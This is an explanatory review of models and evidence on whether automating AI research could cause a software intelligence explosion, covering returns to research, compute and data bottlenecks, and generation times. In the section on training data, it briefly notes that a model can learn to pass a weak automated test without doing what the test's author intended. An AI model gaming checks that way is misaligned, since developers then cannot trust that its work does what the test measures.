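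Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It brings large gains in big training runs but only fairly small gains in small ones, so it would have looked like a minor improvement if nobody had scaled up training. An estimate of r that credits the whole gain to research effort is therefore too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips, which is the setting in which a software intelligence explosion would take place.

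Cunningham and colleagues show how much this could matter with an extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals effective compute, A × T, where T is training compute. They compare this with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more compute, even if it automates all its research and keeps discovering better algorithms.

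They don't think reality is that extreme, but they do accept evidence that past algorithmic progress favoured large training runs. One set of estimates puts improvement in pretraining algorithms at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Another puts improvement in all the software that goes into a model at tenfold a year. If research inputs grow threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, these figures imply values of r of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1, so the choice of efficiency estimate alone can change the result from a clear fade to a strong acceleration.

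A good reply to this objection is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies kept building larger clusters, which gave them little reason to look for anything else. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Nobody knows how fast that search would go, because no leading company has had to rely on it.

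Estimates of r could also be too low, because most measure only gains from pretraining, not those from post-training or better tools for agents. Eth and Davidson suggest that these other gains could as much as double r, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. This is how they get their overall guess of about 1 to 4. But adding these gains is fair only if the research effort behind them grew about as fast as the effort already counted. Work on post-training may well have grown faster, so the upper end of that range looks optimistic.

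A deeper problem is that economists built the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so infinite labour would bring infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

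### More AI researchers or better ones

The equation has a single measure of software quality, A, but software can improve in two ways. It can need less compute to run, so that a company can run more copies of the same AI researcher, or it can become more capable, so that each copy is a better researcher.

Setting E = kA is exactly right only when A measures running efficiency, so that a higher A means more copies of the same AI can run on the same compute. If A measures training efficiency instead, a higher A produces better AIs, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that the gain in ability is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They call this assumption "potentially questionable", and existing estimates of r for AI research depend on it because they use training efficiency. Eth and Davidson offer some reassurance from image recognition, where OpenAI found that training efficiency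 doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. Ord concludes that a model based on efficiency describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as a rough lower bound, since AIs could also choose to make themselves smarter.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and builds a model in which research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research each unit of computing power produces on those tasks.

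A software intelligence explosion requires both the efficiency and the capability of AIs to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, a company might run a million AIs that write excellent code but can't choose which experiments to run, so they would spend most of their time waiting for people to decide. If only capability improves, AIs can take on more kinds of work, but the company can't run any more of them, so the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

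In the model, each 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do by μ%. The effect of that second change depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which is how easily extra work on one task can make up for missing work on another. This gives two versions of r:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

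Progress keeps accelerating only if the smaller of the two is above 1. AI doesn't ever have to automate every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency gains mainly from how quickly the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test has fallen, combined with estimates from training. By this measure, efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The estimated efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

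Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks. He finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. From this he estimates capability returns of about 3.5, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

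Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from across the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7%, efficiency did but capability didn't. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the input ranges he chose. Efficiency mattered most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

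The high capability estimate is uncertain because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's tasks are representative of AI research. Choosing the next experiment may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If many research tasks are like that, the share of work done by humans will shrink more slowly than the time horizon implies. The model also leaves out the compute that companies need for training and experiments, so even its 49% figure assumes that neither need slows progress.

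### Measuring the feedback one link at a time

The models so far mostly use past trends to work out how strong the feedback could become. Cunningham and colleagues instead break the loop into links that AI companies could measure now, while people are still doing part of the research. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

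(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticities multiply, so a single low one can stop the whole loop from accelerating.

The return to research is a version of r that counts computing power as well as people as research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms, which is the slope of the Epoch index against the logarithm of effective compute.

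The remaining link, from capability to research effort, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Anthropic would have passed this threshold if the one-point step from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

The available evidence suggests an effect below the threshold. In early 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain, over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

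Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and much of research depends on computing power, so faster staff don't speed up all of it. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The loop could therefore have been too weak on average over that period and still be approaching the threshold now.

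They also suggest estimating this link from spending. It should equal the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ (gamma), which describes how well a smarter AI substitutes for more copies. Older estimates put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even if γ is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers for the link to reach 0.15. No company publishes that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but that share could still be small, because the starting level is unknown.

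The same numbers provide a rough check on the assumption that research labour grows in proportion to software quality (E = kA). Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives about 1 to 2, so a 1% improvement in algorithms would be equivalent to making an all-AI staff 1% to 2% larger. On these old estimates, the assumption looks reasonable or even a little cautious.

In their note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration a very loose first draft. They are least certain about the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

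Even past the threshold, any of these links can weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the total would fall by only half. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already runs a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

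Progress could also speed up in only a few areas. AI can quickly check whether a change makes training cheaper, so it might become extremely good at that kind of work and keep speeding it up. Other abilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply. Progress on those would stay gradual unless the AI doing the research found a more general improvement, such as a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples.

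## Could scarce computing power, data or hard-to-automate tasks keep progress gradual?

A company that automates its research gains far more labour, but research also needs experiments, which take computing power. Nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a new training method will help, so researchers have to test it. If agents produced a thousand times as many ideas but the company had the same chips, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

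Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three uses of computing power: running experiments (experiment compute), running the AI researchers, and training the next model. A shortage of computing power for any of these could weaken the feedback loop, as could a shortage of data or of people for tasks that AI can't do. How much a shortage matters depends on how easily something plentiful can replace what is scarce.

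### What a thousand times more labour would buy

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company that wants the same amount of research for the least money will use σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

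The standard formula, with equal weights on the two inputs, is:

pace of progress = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experiment compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), so multiplying labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed makes progress √1,000, or about 32, times faster. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the same increase in labour makes progress only 1/(½ + 1/2,000), or about 2, times faster.

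| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit |
| 2 | about 270 times | no limit |

The equal weights are an assumption. Computing power accounted for roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending in the estimate described earlier. Giving compute that weight reduces the 32-fold gain at σ = 1 to tenfold, and the ceiling at σ = 0.7 from about 5 to 2.6.

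Any ceiling on the pace of research is a problem for an intelligence explosion, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Once the pace is close to its maximum, adding researchers can't make up for the growing difficulty, and progress slows. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out that if σ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1, as in the simpler models. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed human staff would then be enough for an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

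If the elasticity is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r has to be multiplied by labour's weight. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a fixed stock of chips therefore cuts r to about a third of its original value. The central estimates for the three subfields of AI fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, all well below the threshold, so an elasticity of 1 isn't high enough to remove the compute bottleneck.

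### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Over that time, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The question is how the companies responded. In their first specification, σ is the slope in:

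ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

A steep slope means that companies bought much more compute per employee as it got cheaper, so the two inputs are good substitutes.

Some of Whitfill and Wu's data are decent. Wages for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, and chip prices come from rental rates. Other figures are rougher, since the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. They had hardly any data on research compute, so they relied on one news report, which said OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

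The slope was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With that slope and equal weights in the formula, a thousand times more labour makes progress about 330 times faster. On this estimate, compute would hardly slow an explosion.

The second specification counts experiments instead of raw computing power. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that as the largest models grow, useful experiments may have to grow with them. They estimated how many near-frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute in its training runs. A company that can learn from runs a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments, but as long as that fraction stays the same, each experiment needs more compute whenever the largest training run grows.

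This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible under the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The answers differ because the price of raw compute fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. Judged by the price of raw compute, that looks like switching to the cheaper input, but judged by the price of experiments, it looks like paying more for something that researchers can't replace.

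Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two estimates. They have better data for the first, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't have changed the slope, and the slope changed completely. The second estimate has a more basic problem. Because they set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, every company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also means that research compute drops out of the calculation, so the second σ depends on whether headcount moved with prices after accounting for the size of training runs, which is only indirect evidence of how much researchers can learn from experiments.

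The first estimate is fragile too. It stays above 2 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89, slightly under the threshold. They describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, which seems generous for the 0.89 result. The second estimate stays close to zero or below it in every check. Neither estimate should change anyone's view much. Prices and headcounts are at least partly measured, but the size of the experiments that research needs is assumed, and that assumption determines the answer.

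### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Before any such estimate existed, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* made the sceptical case, arguing that software research needs both thinking and data from experiments. Of the kinds of software Epoch's researchers had studied, AI had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, both around three- to fourfold a year. They took this as a sign that experiments matter, but acknowledged that it can't show how well thinking could replace them.

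They took their estimate from a study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If AI research were similar, they expected a software explosion to end before efficiency had improved tenfold, though they gave no calculation for that figure. They called the evidence low quality but still considered a software-only explosion unlikely by default.

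In reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of σ imply a maximum pace of anywhere from 2 to 100 times today's, but objects to using these estimates at all. The underlying studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. A σ of 0.7 would imply that trillions of superintelligent researchers, working with today's chips, could speed up progress only about fivefold. Forethought finds any maximum below tenfold implausible, a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers.

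That judgement is easier to accept because the researchers could stop failing experiments early, rewrite every program to use less computing power, and think harder about which experiments to run. They could also run an experiment at a thousandth of the size, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the relevant industry. They don't show whether agents have the skill of the best researchers.

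Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. They can also run twice as many AI researchers if the compute needed to run each one halves too. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever σ is. This removes the ceiling, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

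But this works only if experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful. If researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest runs, better algorithms don't help, because the largest runs use them too. Forethought answers that the world's AI chips can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than they could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total chip supply, yet progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against a strict limit, but it counts the whole world's chips. The companies doing the largest runs may have increased their share enough to avoid a shortage themselves.

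The direct evidence on small experiments is mixed. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a comparison between the transformer and the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. A team that ran only the smallest test would have badly underestimated the transformer, but running both would have shown its advantage growing, using a tiny fraction of the computing power of a full-size run. However, the comparison included no LSTM trained with more than 10^17 operations, so the figure of 20,000 is an extrapolation across six orders of magnitude.

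Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that look good in small runs and stop working in large ones. Other methods show no benefit in small models. For example, training GPT-2 to reason through problems would plausibly have been a waste of time. AI researchers might learn to predict these cases, but they would need some large runs to learn from.

The two camps' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion that increases effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year on fixed hardware at 10–40%. In the later article for Epoch AI, Ho leans towards strong compute bottlenecks but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at around 15%. A much smaller acceleration could happen despite most of these limits. With σ at 0.83, the bottom of the range that Forethought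 considers most likely, a thousand times more labour would still make progress ten times faster for a while.

### Where the data would come from

A lack of useful training data would limit progress even with unlimited chips and researchers. Language models have learned mainly from text that people wrote, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Companies can pay experts to write demonstrations, but experts may struggle to demonstrate how to do something better than any expert can.

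Companies can get around this in coding and mathematics, where tests and proof checkers can score a model's attempts automatically, so reinforcement learning doesn't need anyone to write the solutions. In effect, the company uses computing power to produce new training data, and as the model improves, it can move on to harder problems. The method still needs good problems and good tests, because a model can learn to pass a weak test without doing what the test's author wanted.

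In biology, a computer often can't check the answer. If a model proposes a drug to slow a disease, software can check whether the molecule is chemically possible, but someone still has to make it, test it on cells and eventually give it to patients. Patients differ, so the results are noisy, and they may take years. Running a thousand more copies of the model would produce more proposals without producing any more trial results. A simulation could speed up testing only where it matched real biology closely, and confirming that match requires laboratory data.

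A shortage of data is a weaker reason to expect gradual progress in AI research than in medicine, because AI research is much more like coding and produces its own data as long as there is compute for the experiments.

Data may also explain much of past software progress. Ho notes that developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. One source of data that takes little compute is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But developers must train the larger model first, so distillation is better for catching up with the best models than for surpassing them.

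It's not obvious what a large role for data would imply for takeoff. In 2025, Ho and Whitfill thought that evidence of such a role could lower the chance of a software explosion. In his later article, Ho raised the possibility that AI could cause one just by building better training environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring). They can both be right, depending on who makes the data. Data will slow progress if human experts have to make it, but if agents can make it, it is another kind of software for them to improve. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of this work agents could take over.

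### Tasks that stay human

In some fields, most research work may be something other than thinking. The Epoch AI researchers who made the sceptical case reviewed 14 tasks from an official job survey of medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of the tasks, including one of the five most important. The rest involved work such as preparing tissue samples and planning long studies. The researchers concluded that AI would automate a large share of ordinary work before it could fully take over research.

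Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, however. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. But even a small amount of remaining human work could limit progress. If a team splits its time equally between ten essential tasks and AI learns to do nine of them instantly, the people can all move to the tenth task, making the team ten times faster. Better AI on the other nine won't speed the team up further.

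The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call hard-to-automate tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Davidson, Halperin and colleagues summarise Jones and Tonetti's argument in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* as follows. As AI workers become abundant, each additional one raises output by less, because the work that only people can do limits output. The growth that AI causes therefore trails off on its own.

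How tightly weak links bind depends on another elasticity, this time between tasks. Tadepalli gives a formula for the most research a team could do with unlimited AI labour, compared with what its people could do alone:

maximum = (1 / human share of tasks)^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0 and people do 10% of the tasks, the maximum is 10, as in the example. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which raises the maximum to about 370 because extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for the slow ones. With the same σ, if people do half the tasks, the maximum is about 6. Benjamin Jones (2025), another economist, adds that AI's productivity at the tasks it can do also matters, so a team may stay far below its maximum.

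The main reply to the weak-links argument is that the human share can keep shrinking. Under the formula, the maximum rises about sixfold each time that share halves.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers, who can then help design better chips. Higher output also pays for more research and computing power. Growth becomes explosive (faster than exponential) if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Bottlenecks don't change that result if tasks are automated fast enough.

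They calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate, and a task in hardware research counts for about ten times as much as one in the production of final goods. But these figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, which rules out weak links, so they can't be used against Jones and Tonetti. The separate result about fast automation does answer Jones and Tonetti, but it depends on a speed that nobody has measured. Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how strongly they would hold progress back. By contrast, the labour share and past returns to research have been estimated from data, though only roughly.

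Explosive growth can also be slow to arrive. Davidson and colleagues note that when the feedback loops are barely strong enough to produce it, output may take many decades to diverge to infinity. In a different calibration, with all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere automated, the model reaches that point within six years, but this calculation leaves out the bottlenecks. "Explosive" describes the shape of the growth curve, so someone could accept the model and still expect a gradual takeoff.

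Full automation wouldn't remove the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that adding researchers helps only if they can divide the work into useful parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. The article still predicts that automated research will eventually produce a technological explosion.

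## How quickly can one round of improvement follow another?

The equations behind a software intelligence explosion assume that software improves continuously and that each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before the system can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time this loop takes the generation time. He argues that whether progress could run away to infinity depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

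He compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often don't hear such short steps, and a smooth equation describes the feedback well enough, but steps that last three months are harder to ignore.

### Why the rounds have to shrink

If every round of improvement takes a year, only ten rounds fit into ten years, and ten finite improvements add up to a finite total, however large each one is. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never take less than some minimum time, even one minute.

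Reaching infinity by a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how this could happen. If AI did all the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computing speed would also double the speed of the AI researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. If the first took two years, the total would be:

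2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord doesn't expect real chips to follow this schedule. Each doubling has needed more labour and money than the last, and a factory needs time to produce a new generation of chips however fast the designers think.

The rounds also have to shrink quickly enough. If they last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, though it takes about 12,000 rounds to pass ten years. If they last 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total never reaches 1.65 years.

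Ord's theorem combines these ideas. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Capability goes to infinity by a finite date if and only if:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. The second means that the gains don't shrink so fast that capability levels off.

Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a loop that multiplies capability A by 2^A in every round. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. But if the nth round takes 1/n years, capability is still finite on every date. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, capability reaches infinity even if each round adds just 1/n. That would take about a century, so growth that reaches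 infinity can be far slower for decades than growth that stays finite on every date.

Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any date. Suppose AI improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, it more than doubles in the twelfth month and is about 310 times as capable after a year. The total is still finite on every date, because each month adds a finite amount. In the standard equation, by contrast, accelerating growth always reaches infinity by some date. Once a model includes the length of the rounds, Ord considers accelerating growth that stays finite the default.

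Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the equation that Chan and colleagues use. Any delay, however short, prevents capability from reaching infinity on a finite date. Growth is still very fast, because the number of digits in A eventually multiplies by r during each delay. With r at 1.39 and a three-month delay, the number of digits eventually grows by 39% every three months.

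### From seconds to decades

AI progress comes from several loops of improvement, some much longer than others. An agent can complete one round of improving its own tool set-up (the program and instructions around the model) in seconds. Designing a better pretraining method and training a model with it takes months. Improving hardware usually takes years, and Ord estimates that the longest loops, such as designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (the process that prints the most advanced chips), take decades.

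The hardware loop may be getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of computing power adds about a year to the time needed to build it. At its past growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to around 2035.

A loop that takes seconds can't drive a takeoff on its own if it improves only a small part of the system. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own tools to run out of useful changes quickly unless the underlying model improves too. A software intelligence explosion would therefore depend heavily on how fast companies can improve the model.

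### Doublings that are shorter than a training run

In Chan and colleagues' schedule for an explosion, software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The third doubling takes about 2.6 months (4.5 × 0.76²) and the ninth about 15 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. From the third doubling on, software therefore has to double faster than the company can train a new model.

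The company could still keep to the schedule if each new model brought several doublings at once. The last four of the nine doublings together take a little over three months, so one training run would have to deliver a 16-fold improvement. But the schedule is fast because better AIs do the research, and the company has only the old ones until the run finishes.

Waiting for training runs to finish delays the acceleration considerably but doesn't stop it. In the same equation, progress becomes ten times faster after 17 months if AI researchers improve without any wait. If they improve only at the end of each training run, this takes 21 months with one-month runs, 27 with three-month runs, and 36 with six-month runs. These are low estimates, because they assume that each new model benefits from everything the company discovered while training it.

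The company can also keep to the schedule by shortening its training runs. If training becomes twice as efficient, it can train an equally capable model in half the time, but it can't also use that gain to make the model more capable.

Some improvements, such as more efficient code and repeated post-training of the same model, don't need a new training run. If these gains were large enough, the schedule could hold even with three-month runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence on how strongly time-intensive steps would slow progress.

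### Retraining from scratch

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, Davidson tries to estimate how much retraining would delay the acceleration. He starts from a guess that software has to double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model, and both have to take half as long for progress to be twice as fast. Five doublings halve the time the first step takes. The AI company then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, which halves the time the second step takes. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20% longer.

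Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate steeply. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of software. By the same reasoning, retraining raises that to 3.6, an increase of about 40%. If the pace would otherwise double after a single doubling of software, retraining would raise the requirement to two, an increase of 100%.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model of a company that has just automated all its research, with software doubling every month or so. The company spends half its computing power on research and half on training. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in this model.

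| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the spreadsheet, retraining with a 100-day run makes the explosion take about three times as long, compared with 20% longer in the first analysis. The first analysis gives a smaller delay because it assumes that the company has been shortening its training runs as progress sped up, so they are already brief when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheet, runs are still long when full automation arrives. A gradual transition to full automation could therefore make the final stage faster.

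Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shrunk to a month or less, or gains from post-training and running efficiency are large. The spreadsheet leaves out those gains, which could make its estimated times too long. But it lets the company keep adding training to one model and benefit continuously, so it doesn't really model training a new one from scratch. The spreadsheet sets no minimum round length, which is why software can reach infinity in it.

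### Will training runs get shorter?

In July 2025, Epoch AI examined 38 leading language models and found that training runs had grown about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, at roughly nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to start later with better algorithms and chips. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) made an earlier version of this argument and put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

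The limit falls when progress speeds up, because waiting becomes more valuable. If algorithms and chips improve at steady rates, the best length for a run is one divided by their combined growth rate. Epoch AI's estimates are threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for the computing power that a dollar buys, which gives:

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If algorithms improved ten times faster while chips kept improving at their old rate, the first term would be ten times larger and the answer would fall to about one month.

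This supports Davidson's assumption that companies would shorten their runs as progress accelerated. But a one-month run does only a ninth as much computation as a nine-month run on the same chips, and it's unclear how short a useful run can get. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These reports would at least show whether rounds were getting shorter.

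### How much of the work can happen at once?

Adding chips or researchers doesn't always shorten a round, because some steps have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that even within a training run, some computations can't start until earlier ones finish. With more chips, a company can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to finish each one sooner.

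Researchers also have to coordinate, which Trammell thinks may be much easier for AIs than for people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model also share its biases, and he suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as the software behind Anthropic's teams of agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models of an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are developing, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed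 up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Even a reliable estimate of r above 1 wouldn't settle whether an explosion will happen. Trammell proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of agents work on the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much improved coordination tools help. He considers this question important and barely studied.

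Even with unlimited research effort, the length of the development cycle would limit how quickly AI could improve. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) describes how improvements feed into later ones with a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. It compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder the next improvements become. When this number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one cycle to the next. More research effort speeds up this growth, but the effects can multiply by at most the reproduction number each cycle. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effects can at most double every six months.

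### Where the acceleration levels off

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can make rounds of improvement arbitrarily short. In the takeoff he considers plausible, human research at first produces steady exponential growth. As AI does more of the research, rounds get shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles at a much faster exponential, assuming each round still brings about the same percentage gain. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches a ceiling. That ceiling could come from the chips, the design of neural networks or the available training data, and is possibly far below the limits of intelligence itself.

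For example, suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 25% less time than the last. If rounds can keep getting shorter without limit, capability reaches infinity after four years. If no round can take less than a month, the first nine rounds still take 44 months and make AI 512 times as capable, but after that capability doubles once a month. After four years, AI is about 4,000 times as capable as at the start, and it improves another 4,000-fold over the next year unless it hits a ceiling.

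Measurements from the first 44 months couldn't distinguish these two futures. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about how returns will change, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion.

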